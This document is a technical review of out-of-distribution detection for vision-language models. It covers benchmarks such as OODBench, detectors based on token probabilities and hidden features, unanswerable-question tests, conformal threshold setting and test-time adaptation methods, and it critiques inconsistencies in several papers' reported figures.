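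Methods designed for long-tailed data would have made a closer comparison. With CIFAR100-LT as the ID data, EAT had an AUROC of 0.803 on Textures and VMF-GOS had 0.711, both with the smaller ResNet-18. The adapter had 0.963. Its larger network alone is unlikely to explain such a large lead over these two methods and over CIDER, which reached 0.904 with balanced data.

The setup leaves several possible explanations for the results. Yang and colleagues say they used no extra open-world data to separate ID from OOD images, but they don't say whether the ResNet-34 was pretrained on other images. It is also unclear what captions the model used, because OpenMMlo, the captioned dataset they built, extends ImageNet-LT, iNaturalist 2018 and Places-LT but not CIFAR-100.

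They don't state $k$ either, and the choice matters more with long-tailed data. Ming and colleagues used $k = 300$ on CIFAR-100, where each class has 500 stored features. If a class has only five stored features, at least 295 of each image's 300 nearest neighbours must belong to other classes.

On Texture, the AUROC of 0.963 is unusually high for an FPR95 of 45.1%. If the ID and OOD scores were normally distributed with equal variance, that FPR95 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.89. The lowest-scoring 5% of ID images fall below a threshold that 45.1% of the texture images pass, so these wrongly ordered pairs make up $0.05 \times 0.451$, or 2.3%, of all pairs of an ID and an OOD image. The AUROC implies that only 3.7% of all pairs are in the wrong order, so at least three-fifths of the errors involve that lowest 5%. It seems that the detector separates most ID images from textures very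 well but gives a small group of them lower scores than many textures. The tail classes are the most likely source of this group, but the paper gives no detection results by class size.

### The missing collection

Yang and colleagues list five OOD datasets in their experimental setup but report results for only four, omitting the scene dataset Places365. The caption of the results table in their 2024 version also mentions Places365, although the table has no column for it. Yang, Lu and Yu's (2025) project page for the published paper shows the same four datasets.

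Places365 was hard for nearly every method that Ming and colleagues tested. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, none of their 12 methods had an FPR95 below 70%, and CIDER had 79.6%. Including Places365 raises CIDER's average from 38.7% to 46.9%. If the adapter had done as well as CIDER on Places365, its headline average would rise from 26.6% to 37.2%, though it would probably keep its lead.

### Classification and the ablations

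The rest of the evidence concerns classification. Yang and colleagues' model, trained from scratch on ImageNet-LT, reached 67.6% accuracy, compared with 60.9% for LiVT, an image-only method with the same type of encoder. On classes with fewer than 20 training images, their model reached 48.9% and LiVT reached 41.0%.

Part of this gain may come from the captions, which were generated by InstructBLIP, a much larger vision-language model. Yang and colleagues masked the class names in them, but the remaining text can still hint at the class. On the project page, the caption of a test photograph labelled "harmonica" describes a masked object as a musical instrument often associated with blues and folk music. The classifier combines image and text features, so if it receives such captions at test time, it has information that LiVT lacks.

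The advantage nearly disappears when the model starts from CLIP's weights. Its accuracy on ImageNet-LT is then 77.2%, the same as VL-LTR's and 0.2 points above that of LIFT, two other methods that fine-tune CLIP on long-tailed data. It remains ahead of LIFT on the rarest classes, with 74.1% against 71.5%.

In the same comparison, ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet-LT reduced CLIP's accuracy on tail classes, those with fewer than 20 training images, from 69.6% to 39.9%. This loss is hard to see in the accuracy over all classes, which fell only from 70.5% to 68.5%.

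Yang and colleagues also removed the adapter from each training stage. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-LT in both versions of the paper:

| Adapter in pre-training | Adapter in fine-tuning | 2024 version | 2025 version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | 53.5% | 56.0% |
| Yes | No | 55.7% | 58.7% |
| No | Yes | 60.0% | 65.1% |
| Yes | Yes | 63.8% | 69.4% |

Most of the gain comes from fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because a classifier has explicit class centres, whereas pre-training only aligns images with captions and contains the classes implicitly.

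The 2024 version has no mixture of experts or router. Accuracy is higher in the 2025 version, but something besides the router must also have changed, because accuracy rose by 2.5 points even in the row where neither stage uses the adapter. The detection results are identical in the two versions, so they provide no evidence that routing helps to detect OOD images.

Another ablation varied $\kappa$. The middle column, calculated from the formula with $\varepsilon = 1$, shows how far from a centre the function falls to half its peak:

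| $\kappa$ | Angle at half the peak | Accuracy on ImageNet-LT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 41° | 67.2% |
| 16 | 20° | 69.4% |
| 64 | 10° | 64.9% |
| 128 | 7° | 61.1% |

A peak of moderate width works best. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop at high $\kappa$ to a peak so narrow that the model is hard to train. When they let training adjust $\kappa$, it moved only from 16 to 16.37 and accuracy was 68.3%. In the 2024 version, they attribute this small change partly to a low learning rate, so the change isn't good evidence that 16 is close to the best value.

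The most important gap in the evidence is that none of these ablations measures detection. The nearest-neighbour score is the same as with plain cosine, so any gain in detection would have to come from better features learned through T-distributed training. The paper doesn't test this directly by comparing two models trained on CIFAR100-LT with the same encoder and captions, one with the usual softmax over cosines and one with the T-distributed function, and scoring both by nearest neighbours. It also reports no AUROC or FPR95 for the vision-language model trained on ImageNet-LT, although that dataset comes with 18,000 images for testing OOD detection.

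The code is public, but no one appears to have independently replicated the detection results. The same three researchers have since applied the idea of concept drift to the written reasoning of multi-modal models during reinforcement fine-tuning, mainly for diagnosis from chest images (Yang, Lu and Yu, 2025, *Walking the Tightrope*).

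## Detection in models that answer in words

A generative vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It might describe the lynx from the forest camera as "a lynx", "some kind of wild cat" or "a domestic cat". The user doesn't have to give it a list of names first, so a detector has no list to check the image against.

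Companies often keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't check whether a model has seen lynxes. Many commercial systems also return only text, so users can't fit a distribution to the internal features a detector relies on.

### What in-distribution can mean

The user can still define ID by putting a list in the prompt, such as "domestic cat, red fox, roe deer or none of these". Someone who fine-tunes a model for one job can count that job's data as ID. Without a list or fine-tuning for one job, the definition has to come from what the model has learned.

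In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) call an object OOD if it is incidental to the scene or looks very different from typical examples of its class. A handbag in a shop window would be ID, while one half hidden under a café table could be OOD. They argue that classes are the wrong basis for defining OOD. Older tests use classes that were absent from training, but a model trained on web data has few such classes, and outsiders usually can't verify that one is absent. Even very rare objects may have appeared in the training data.

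They find such objects by scoring pairs of images and class names with CLIP and BLIP-2, another vision-language model. Each model flags a pair if its score is below 0.05 or if another class scores higher for the same image. Pairs that both models flag form a hard set, OOD-H, and pairs that only one flags form an easier set, OOD-S. The images come from two collections of everyday scenes and two of driving scenes, and people check a sample of the results.

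The justification is that an ideally trained contrastive model gives image $x$ and name $c$ the score

$$f(x,c) = \tau \log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c)} + b(x)$$

so a high score means that the image makes the name much more likely than usual. The term $b(x)$ is the same for every name, so it cancels when the names compete for one image. It doesn't cancel when a fixed threshold compares raw scores from different images, so the theory supports the ranking rule better than the threshold.

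Only one class can come first under the ranking rule, so in a photograph of a person, a dog and a bicycle, the rule as written flags at least two of the three as OOD. OOD here therefore means something close to "not the main subject".

### What OODBench asks and finds

OODBench contains about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, 22,000 on the easier set and 18,000 on the hard one. For each pair, the model has to say whether the image contains the class and, separately, whether it does not. A model that always answers "yes" gets 50%. These are the accuracies of the ten models:

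| Model | ID | OOD-S | OOD-H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8% | 64.5% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 89.1% | 64.4% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 84.8% | 63.0% | 60.7% |
| InternVL2-8B | 90.9% | 69.6% | 59.1% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.7% | 68.7% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.7% | 73.0% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4% | 64.7% | 68.7% |
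| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |

Every model scored 22 to 33 percentage points lower on the hard set than on the ID set. Most of these models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the strongest systems of 2026 would do.

OODBench also doesn't test whether a model can flag an image as out-of-distribution. A wrong answer gets the same score whether the model gives it hesitantly or with complete confidence.

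Another limitation is that Lin and colleagues treated difficult images as unfamiliar ones when they chose the number of scoring models. They tried one to four and found that the tested models generally did worst on images selected by two scoring models. They took this as a sign that those images come closest to the tested models' real OOD data. But a handbag can be hard to spot because it is small and in shadow, even if the model was trained on many images of handbags.

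### Asking the model

The simplest detection method is to ask the model whether the image shows anything on the list. This works even when the system returns only text. But a yes-or-no answer has no threshold to adjust, so the user can't trade missed lynxes against rejected foxes except by rewording the prompt.

Rewording the prompt can drastically change a model's answers. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B on UNK-VQA, a set of questions about images in which one of the options is "Unanswerable". With an ordinary prompt, the model answered 37.5% of the answerable questions correctly and recognised 33.2% of the unanswerable ones. When told to decline if the evidence was insufficient, it recognised 93.8% of the unanswerable questions but answered only 6.1% of the answerable ones correctly. The instruction mostly made the model decline more often,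 whether or not the question was answerable.

*Reflexive Guidance* (2024) has the model generate concepts suited to each image and uses them to guide detection. These concepts can serve as negative labels. For the lynx photograph, the model might generate "lynx" and "bobcat", which are better alternatives to "domestic cat" than most words mined from a dictionary. This helps only if the model recognises the animal well enough to generate such labels.

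Asking the model to reason first has mixed effects. In Lin and colleagues' tests, a step-by-step prompt raised Gemini's accuracy on the hard set from 63.5% to 73.5%, but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ID images from 92.0% to 78.1%. *PROGRESSLM* (2026), which asks models how far a task has progressed, found that reasoning helped most of them recognise when the question made no sense.

### Token probabilities

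Some systems also return the probability of each token they write. For an image $x$, a prompt $q$ and an answer with tokens $w_1,\dots,w_T$, a common score is the average log probability:

$$S(x) = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}, x, q)$$

This score mixes uncertainty about the image with uncertainty about the wording. Suppose a model would answer "a fox" 40% of the time, "red fox" 35%, "Vulpes vulpes" 20% and "a dog" 5%. No answer has a probability above 40%, although the three that mean a fox total 95%. Semantic entropy corrects for this by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning and calculating the entropy across the groups. In this example, grouping lowers the entropy from 1.21 to 0.20.

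Grouping can't correct a confident mistake. If the model answers "a domestic cat" with 98% probability for the lynx, the score is high even though the answer is wrong, just as with CLIP's top class probability. The score also depends on the question. If the model is asked whether the lynx photograph shows an animal, it should correctly answer "yes" with near certainty.

### Distributions over hidden features

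When a model's weights are public, a user can fit a distribution to its hidden features, the vectors it computes at each layer before it writes an answer. These can hold information that the answer leaves out. *CLOSE* (2026) looked for hallucinated objects, which a model mentions although they aren't in the image. It asked the model whether each mentioned object was there and took the probability that the model gave. Among mentions with similar probabilities, this probability separated real objects from hallucinated ones with an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.77. Adding hidden features raised the AUROC to between 0.65 and 0.86. Features from the middle layers were the most useful.

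A generative model has a feature for every token, so the user has to decide how to combine them. One method for text models averages the features and computes a Mahalanobis distance. *AP-OOD* (2026) points out that averaging can hide the difference between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. For example, in one dimension, two tokens at −1 and 1 have the same average as two tokens at 0. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which monitors models that control robots, computes a distance at each token position and takes the largest, so a single unusual token can flag the input.

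In *GEM*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested a fitted distribution on a model that operates apps from screenshots and written instructions. They fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on AITZ, a dataset of 18,643 screens and actions from Android apps, which they treated as ID. For OOD data, they used screens and instructions from eight other datasets covering phones, computers and web browsers.

The detector turns each screenshot and its instruction into one feature. It averages the training features to find their centre, then measures each feature's distance $d$ from that centre. It fits a mixture of one-dimensional Gaussians to these distances:

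$$p(d) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{a_j}{s_j\sqrt{2\pi}}\; e^{-(d-c_j)^2/(2s_j^2)}$$

Component $j$ has weight $a_j$, mean $c_j$ and standard deviation $s_j$. The number of components, $m$, comes from a standard criterion that penalises extra components. The detector accepts a new input if its distance is within $n$ standard deviations of at least one component's mean.

Suppose the training distances cluster around 10 and 20, with a standard deviation of 1, and $n$ is 3. The detector accepts distances from 7 to 13 and from 17 to 23. It flags an input at 15 or at the centre, where there were no training inputs. But it ignores direction, so an input at distance 10 passes even if it lies on the opposite side of the centre from every training example.

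GEM classified every input correctly on five of the eight datasets, and its accuracy on the other three was 99.4%, 96.9% and 89.5%. It beat the best competing method on each dataset by an average of 23.7 percentage points. Token probabilities did poorly, with AUROCs of 0.67 on phones and 0.57 on computers and browsers. A distance computed from the best single layer reached 0.76 on phones and 0.90 on the other two platforms.

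Perfect scores from a single distance suggest that the test was easy. Every screen from another dataset counted as OOD, so a different screen size, language or layout may have been enough to identify it. A stricter test would hold out some of the apps in AITZ and check whether the detector flags their screens.

Other results suggest that the distance distinguishes datasets more than it predicts failure. Within AITZ, the model tended to choose the right action more often for inputs farther from the centre. When Wu and colleagues used OS-Atlas instead of Qwen2-VL, detection accuracy on the phone datasets fell to 33.1%, which they attribute partly to OS-Atlas having been trained on most of those datasets. If so, the detector may have correctly classified them as in-distribution, although the test counted this as an error.

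The detector was still useful in a practical trial. On a mixture of AITZ and one OOD dataset, the fine-tuned model chose the right action in 49.4% of steps. Passing the flagged steps to GPT-4o raised this to 58.8%, although passing it randomly chosen steps might also have helped. Detection added only 0.05 seconds per test input.

### A multimodal model as helper

A generative model can also help set up a CLIP-like detector. EOE gives a language model only the names of the accepted classes, whereas *Vision Also You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a multimodal model both the names and pictures.

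For near-OOD detection, MM-OOD picks one photograph from each accepted class, the one whose CLIP feature is closest to the class average. It gives this photograph and the class name to the multimodal model LLaVA, which proposes similar classes. For a photograph of a wildcat, LLaVA might propose "lynx".

The same procedure worked badly for far-OOD detection, because the photographs kept LLaVA's suggestions too close to the accepted classes. MM-OOD therefore groups the accepted classes into broad categories and prompts for something unlike them. An image generator draws the suggestion, and LLaVA proposes a final name based on the drawing.

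CLIP compares each new image with the $K$ accepted names and the $L$ proposed ones. With $p_i$ for the softmax probability of name $i$, the score is

$$S(x) = \max_{i \le K} p_i - 0.25\max_{K < k \le K+L} p_k$$

The far-OOD test used birds, cars, food and pets as four separate ID datasets, with the usual plants, scenes and textures as OOD data. These are the averages, with 12 proposed names per accepted class for the two methods that use them:

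| Method | AUROC | FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MCM | 0.986 | 5.8% |
| EOE, with LLaVA | 0.995 | 1.7% |
| Highest raw similarity | 0.995 | 1.6% |
| MM-OOD | 0.996 | 1.4% |

MM-OOD performed best, but using the highest similarity with an accepted name did almost as well without any proposed names. Imagined outliers can improve detection only slightly when the detector just has to tell pets from textures.

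### Immuno-VLM

*Immuno-VLM* (Fang, Fang and Ji, 2026) also uses a language model to describe possible outliers, but trains on the descriptions. Its detector is CLIP-like and doesn't write answers. For each accepted class, the language model describes look-alikes, such as "husky" for "wolf", and the class in impossible settings, such as "car underwater". A filter meant to exclude synonyms and irrelevant descriptions keeps only those whose cosine similarity with the class centre is between 0.3 and 0.7.

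The class centre combines the average image feature with the text feature of the class name. A small network adjusts CLIP's image features while CLIP stays unchanged. One part of the loss uses a vMF model to pull images towards their class centres. Another part penalises an image whose cosine similarity with one of its class's outlier descriptions exceeds 0.2. The score is the highest similarity with a class centre minus a multiple of the highest similarity with an outlier description.

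On ImageNet-O, Immuno-VLM had an AUROC of 0.834 and an FPR95 of 28.5%, compared with 0.745 and 46.2% for MCM. In an ablation on the same images, the AUROC was 0.682 with random vectors as outliers, 0.725 with random dictionary words and 0.798 with unfiltered descriptions from the language model, so the content of the descriptions seems to matter.

However, several of the figures are hard to reconcile, so the claim of a new state of the art needs an independent test. Unadjusted CLIP-B/16 has an ImageNet accuracy of 78.2% in this comparison, but Kim and Hwang measured 66.6%. On iNaturalist, Immuno-VLM accepted 31.1% of OOD images, while NegLabel accepted only 1.9% in its original test with the same encoder. Fang and colleagues also report that removing the filter's upper limit cut ImageNet accuracy by 12% because synonyms then counted as outliers, yet their ablation without any filter shows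 a loss of less than one point.

They also offer a proof that the descriptions limit the number of accepted OOD images. The proof assumes that the class centres are farther from the outlier descriptions than an image is from its own correct description. In CLIP, a matching image and text with a cosine similarity of 0.3 are about 1.18 apart. The filter keeps only descriptions closer than that to the class centre, so this assumption fails for typical CLIP features.

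### Questions with no valid answer

*Unsolvable Problem Detection* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model declines to answer multiple-choice questions that have no valid answer. In absent answer detection, the correct option is missing, for example when the photograph shows a fox and the options are "cat" and "deer". In incompatible answer set detection, the options have nothing to do with the question. In incompatible visual question detection, the question doesn't fit the image, such as a question about the colour of a car when there is no car. GPT-4V and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, strong models at the time, both struggled with these questions.

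Hasanov and colleagues give newer results for LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B, a small model from 2024, so their scores are not a guide to the best current systems. Each cell shows the accuracy on ordinary questions, then the share of unsolvable ones that the model declined:

| Method | Correct option missing | Options unrelated | Question doesn't fit image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary prompt | 81.1%, 32.3% | 78.8%, 65.3% | 76.3%, 78.1% |
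| Prompt that encourages declining | 75.7%, 56.1% | 73.8%, 87.2% | 63.0%, 97.1% |
| Rejecting answers with low token probability | 61.6%, 78.7% | 72.2%, 84.2% | 78.3%, 76.3% |
| Dr. No | 80.4%, 40.9% | 77.9%, 77.4% | 75.1%, 84.6% |

Dr. No, their own method, changes the model's hidden features while it reads the prompt. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden feature into a few active components, to find which components are more active when the model correctly declines and which are more active when it correctly answers. It then strengthens the first group and weakens the second. Ordinary accuracy fell only slightly, but the model still declined only 40.9% of questions whose correct option was missing, about half the share declined using token probability. *CLIP-UP*, which its 2025 paper describes as a lightweight addition to existing models, instead uses CLIP to help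 them detect unanswerable questions.

Hasanov and colleagues prefer a stricter measure, the share of question pairs in which the model answers the ordinary version correctly and declines the unsolvable one. They report 37.2% for unrelated options with the ordinary prompt. But if the model got 78.8% of the ordinary versions and 65.3% of the unsolvable versions right, it must have got both right in at least 44.1% of pairs. The stricter measure must use different questions or another counting rule, so it can't be compared directly with the figures in the table.

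### Declining and recognising

Declining to answer is different from recognising an unfamiliar image. A model should decline to name the colour of the car in an ordinary photograph of a fox that contains no car. It can correctly answer "six" when asked how many legs are visible on a beetle from an unlisted species, even though a detector set up for the listed species should flag the photograph. A model may also decline because its prompt encourages caution, whether or not the image is unfamiliar.

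The two tasks overlap when the answer options are the list of accepted classes. If a question shows a lynx and offers the options "domestic cat", "red fox" and "roe deer", it tests absent answer detection, and the image is also OOD by the usual definition for CLIP. Absent answer questions were the hardest kind of unsolvable question for LLaVA 1.6, which declined to answer only 32.3% of them with an ordinary prompt.

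Absent answer detection still can't show whether a model detects unfamiliar images, because the ordinary and unsolvable versions of each question use the same image. A detector that scores only the image would give both versions the same score, so its AUROC would be exactly 0.5 however well it detected new animals. A test for unfamiliar images has to change the image and keep the question and options fixed.

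## Setting the threshold and keeping it valid

Published tests mostly don't show how to set a threshold. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, and FPR95 uses a threshold set on the test's own ID images. The owner of a forest camera has to choose a threshold before the first OOD animal, such as a lynx, appears, usually with no OOD images to test it on.

### From a score to a decision

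The usual method needs only ID images. The user scores a set of ID images not used to fit the detector and takes the 5th percentile of the scores as the threshold. With 1,000 images, that is the 50th-lowest score. The detector flags anything that scores lower, which should include about 5% of future ID images. The set has to be separate because a fitted model gives its training images higher scores than new ones.

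The real false-alarm rate depends on which photographs are in the held-out set. With 1,000 photographs it will usually be between 3.7% and 6.4%, but with 100 it could easily be from 2% to 10%.

Even if the detector flags only the intended 5% of ID images, most of its flags can be false alarms when OOD images are rare. Suppose the camera takes 10,000 photographs, 100 of which show unlisted animals, and the detector accepts 95% of ID images and 25% of OOD images. It flags 75 of the 100 photographs of unlisted animals and 495 of the other 9,900, so only 75 of its 570 flags (about 13%) are correct. If 1,000 of the photographs showed unlisted animals, 750 of its 1,200 flags (62.5%) would be correct.

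The user can lower the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but more unlisted animals then slip through. The table shows the trade-off for the camera with 100 unlisted animals, assuming that ID and OOD scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread:

| ID images flagged | False alarms | Unlisted animals flagged | Flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 495 | 75 | 13% |
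| 1% | 99 | 50 | 34% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 22 | 69% |

The best row depends on what the flags are for. Someone hoping to record the first lynx in a region may be willing to look through 570 photographs to find it. An automatic system that stops a machine at every flag probably needs the last row, or a better detector.

### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value uses the same held-out scores but comes with a guarantee. If the held-out images have scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ and a new image has score $s$, then

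$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \le s\}}{n+1}$$

where $\#$ counts the held-out scores that are no higher than the new one. The detector flags the image if $p \le 0.05$. With 99 held-out images, it flags a new image when at most four of them score as low.

The probability that the detector flags a new ID image is guaranteed to be at most 5%, provided that the held-out images and the new one are exchangeable. This means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new image's score is then equally likely to have any rank among all $n+1$ scores. With 99 held-out images, the probability that its score is among the lowest five of 100 is 5%.

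This argument works for any score and needs no assumption about the distribution of features. That is an advantage over a threshold calculated from a fitted Gaussian, which can reject far more ordinary images than intended.

However, the 5% is an average over all the held-out sets the user might have drawn, so a threshold set with a particular 100 images can still flag more than 5% of ID images. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many lynxes the detector accepts. A p-value of 0.03 doesn't mean the image has a 3% chance of being ID. In the example with 570 flags, 87% of the flagged images are ID.

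Exchangeability often fails in practice. If the held-out photographs come from summer and snow lowers the scores of ID images by one standard deviation, a 5% false-alarm rate becomes 26% (again assuming normal scores). Separately, if a camera takes a burst of ten frames per animal and some go into the training data and others into the held-out set, the held-out scores will be too high. Holding out whole visits prevents this split.

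A simple check is to label a random sample of recent photographs and count how many of the ID images the detector flags. If it flags 20 out of 200 when it should flag about 10, the threshold is probably out of date, since chance alone would produce 20 or more less than 1% of the time.

### A class with ten images

A single global threshold can meet its target false-alarm rate even if the detector wrongly flags every image of a rare class. Suppose 10 of 10,000 ID photographs show wildcats. A detector that flags 500 of the 10,000 has a false-alarm rate of 5%, even if those 500 include every wildcat.

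The obvious remedy is a separate threshold for each class, but ten held-out wildcats are too few to set one that only 5% of wildcats would score below. The lowest threshold they support is the lowest of their ten scores. On average, a new wildcat has a 1/11 (9.1%) chance of scoring below it, and there is an 11% chance that more than 20% of wildcats would. The user also needs wildcat photographs to fit the class.

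Class-wise thresholds are also difficult to apply because the true class of a new image is unknown. The detector can calculate a p-value for each class and flag the image only if all of them are 0.05 or lower. The 5% guarantee then holds for every class separately, because the true class is always among those tested. But with ten held-out images, the p-value for wildcats can never be lower than 0.091, so the detector would accept every image, including photographs of empty forest. Each class needs at least 19 held-out images before this rule can flag anything at 5%.

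A compromise is to pool the rare classes. Five rare species with ten held-out photographs each give 50 scores, enough to set a shared threshold. Each score is measured against the animal's own class. The guarantee then covers the group as a whole, so one species may still have far more false alarms than the others.

### Storing test images with AdaNeg

The user can let the detector learn from the images it receives. Fixed negative labels have to be chosen before anyone knows which objects outside the listed classes will appear. *AdaNeg* (Zhang and Zhang, 2024) supplements these labels with image features that the detector collects during use.

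AdaNeg first calculates NegLabel's score, the share of an image's total similarity that falls on accepted names. It stores the image's feature under the closest negative label if the share is below 0.25, and under the closest accepted name if the share is at least 0.75. It stores nothing for shares in between. Each name has room for ten features. When those are full, a new feature replaces the one with the least decisive score if its own score is more decisive.

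For each name $i$, AdaNeg then builds a new centre from the stored features and the name's own text feature, written together as $m_{i1}, m_{i2},\dots$:

$$c_i \propto \sum_{l} e^{-5.5\,(1 - v\cdot m_{il})}\; m_{il}$$

Here $v$ is the feature of the test image, so stored features more similar to it get more weight. A stored photograph with a cosine of 0.8 gets about 16 times the weight of a text feature with a cosine of 0.3. AdaNeg recalculates the share with these centres and adds 0.1 times the result to the original share.

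With ImageNet as the ID data, average FPR95 on the usual four collections fell from 25.4% to 18.9%. Most of the improvement came from SUN, where it fell from 20.5% to 9.5%, and Textures, where it fell from 43.6% to 31.3%. On near-OOD images FPR95 fell only from 69.5% to 67.5%, so the method does little to detect images that resemble the ID classes, such as a lynx among cats. The memory takes up 215 MB, and the detector processes 476 images per second instead of 592.

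The choice of threshold can greatly change how many OOD images are accepted. In a test with chest X-rays as ID data and CT scans as OOD data, AdaNeg raised AUROC from 0.635 to 0.935, but FPR95 stayed at 100%. A few X-rays evidently scored lower than every CT scan, so a threshold that accepted 95% of the X-rays also accepted all the scans. Given the AUROC, a threshold that accepted 90% of the X-rays would have accepted at most about 30% of the scans.

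The gains depend on how common OOD images are. Zhang and Zhang mixed ImageNet and SUN images in different proportions and measured FPR95:

| ID images per OOD image | NegLabel | AdaNeg | AdaNeg with adjusted limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 21.0% | 9.8% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 20.9% | 15.6% | 13.0% |
| 100 | 21.5% | 20.7% | 15.6% |
| 1,000 | 23.7% | 26.3% | 18.4% |

The base-rate problem also affects the negative memory. If ID images outnumber OOD images 1,000 to one and 1% of ID images score below the limit of 0.25, about ten ID images enter the memory for every OOD image. The adjusted version estimates the ID share $r$ among the last 10,000 images and stores an image as a negative only if it scores below $0.5\,(1-\max(0.5, r))$. When $r$ is 0.99, this lowers the limit from 0.25 to 0.005.

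Newer methods adapt in other ways. *Activation Matters* (2026) picks the negative labels that respond most strongly to images seen during use. *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) updates a text memory and an image memory, and reports an FPR95 45.98% lower than strong negative-label methods on ImageNet. This must be a relative reduction, since NegLabel's FPR95 is only 25.4%. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that better negatives cannot fix the gap between text centres and the best image centres, and learns new centres from the stream of unlabelled images.

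### Re-estimating the classes with DOTA

Han, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *DOTA*, apply the same idea to Gaussian class models. Each class mean starts at the text feature of the class name. Every new image then moves every mean, in proportion to the probability $P_k(x)$ that CLIP's ordinary classifier gives to class $k$:

$$\mu_k^{\text{new}} = \frac{c_k\,\mu_k + P_k(x)\,x}{c_k + P_k(x)}, \qquad c_k^{\text{new}} = c_k + P_k(x)$$

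The count $c_k$ starts at 1, so the text feature has the weight of one photograph. A similar rule updates the covariances, which DOTA then averages over the classes. The final classifier adds the Gaussian model's outputs to CLIP's, giving the Gaussian model more weight as more images arrive.

DOTA raised CLIP-B/16's classification accuracy from 68.3% to 70.7% on ImageNet, and from 64.6% to 69.0% on average across ten other datasets. On the second half of the stream from each of those ten, the average was 70.0%. Without the covariance, the average over the full streams was 66.9%. Han and colleagues didn't test OOD detection, and DOTA has no step that rejects an unlisted object before learning from it.

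They also tried asking a person to label the images CLIP was least sure of, defined as those whose highest class probability was in the lowest 5% of all those seen so far. CLIP was right about only 25.9% of the selected images, and labelling them raised average accuracy on the ten datasets from 69.0% to 71.0%.

A running percentile is a sensible way to allocate a reviewer's time, but it would make a poor OOD threshold because it flags about 5% of the stream whatever the stream contains. If lynxes moved into the area and appeared in a fifth of the photographs, the detector would still flag only about 5%.

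### Holding the threshold still with T-QPM

*T-QPM* (Naiknaware and Sekeh, 2026) sets the threshold once, at a chosen percentile of the scores of the ID training images from the first time period. In each later period, it adjusts the score to keep that threshold valid, without changing CLIP. It recalculates what a typical image of each class looks like from newly labelled ID images, and retrains the two weights on the parts of the score.

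The score combines four comparisons. Two compare the image with the class names and with the typical images, and the other two compare the image's caption with both. This limits where the method can be used, since photographs from a forest camera, for example, have no captions.

Part of the training loss discourages sudden changes in how many ID images fall below the threshold. For a threshold $\delta$ and score $S$, T-QPM calculates

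$$A_t = \text{average of } \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\delta - S(x))/\kappa}}$$

over the ID images of period $t$. Each term is close to 1 for an image well below the threshold and close to 0 for one well above it, so $A_t$ approximates the share of ID images that the detector would flag. (The paper describes it as the share above the threshold, but the penalty is the same either way.) The penalty is $|A_t - A_{t-1}|$, plus the same quantity for blurred or compressed copies of the images. Because it compares each period only with the one before, small changes can add up. A rise of one percentage point per period would turn 5% into 14% after nine periods.

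The tests used CLEAR100, a collection of photographs divided into ten time periods. With COCO's images of everyday scenes as OOD data, T-QPM's FPR95 rose from 17.4% in an early period to 20.5% in a late one, while MCM's rose from 31.1% to 39.3%. In a separate experiment, removing the penalty raised FPR95 from 10.3% to 24.9%.

The full model's FPR95 is 10.3% in the penalty experiment but 17.4% in the main comparison, although the setting appears to be the same. MCM's figures are strangely regular. On CLEAR100, its FPR95 rises by exactly 8.2 percentage points between the early and late periods for all five OOD collections, and switching from CLIP-B/16 to CLIP-B/32 adds exactly 2.0 points in every case. Separate measurements would hardly ever agree so closely, so the comparison needs an independent rerun.

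The main results also don't show whether the fixed threshold stays valid, because FPR95 is computed with a new threshold for each test. A direct check would keep the first period's threshold and report the share of ID images flagged in each later period.

### How updating goes wrong

A detector that learns from the images it accepts will also learn from those it accepts wrongly. In the example with 10,000 photographs, the detector accepts 25 unlisted animals, which are only 0.3% of the accepted images. But if all 25 are lynxes labelled as wildcats, and the detector has also accepted ten real wildcats, then 25 of the 35 images in its updated wildcat model are lynxes. The class centre is now much nearer to the lynxes than to the wildcats, so the next lynx scores higher than the next wildcat. The harm is greatest in rare classes because they have few correct images to outweigh the wrong ones.

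DOTA's rule would let in even more, because it adds every image to the accepted classes. The probabilities $P_k(x)$ always sum to one, so each lynx photograph adds the weight of one full photograph, divided among the listed animals.

Common species can outweigh rare ones in the same way. If the camera takes 3,000 photographs of domestic cats and CLIP gives each a 1% probability of being a wildcat, together they count as 30 wildcats, while ten real wildcats count as at most ten. Domestic cats would therefore contribute most of the weight to the wildcat centre, even though CLIP classified each one with very high confidence.

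In AdaNeg, a rare class may never get a stored image, so its centre remains a text feature. Because of the modality gap, a photograph of a wildcat could then match stored photographs of something unlisted better than it matches the word "wildcat". The photograph may still pass if it resembles stored photographs of domestic cats, since the score adds up all the accepted classes.

Storing only confident images reduces contamination. *Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) adds test images to a nearest-neighbour detector only if their scores fall outside a margin around the threshold, because storing every image adds noise and may make detection worse. But images misjudged with high confidence are still stored, and the margin tends to exclude unusual images of rare classes.

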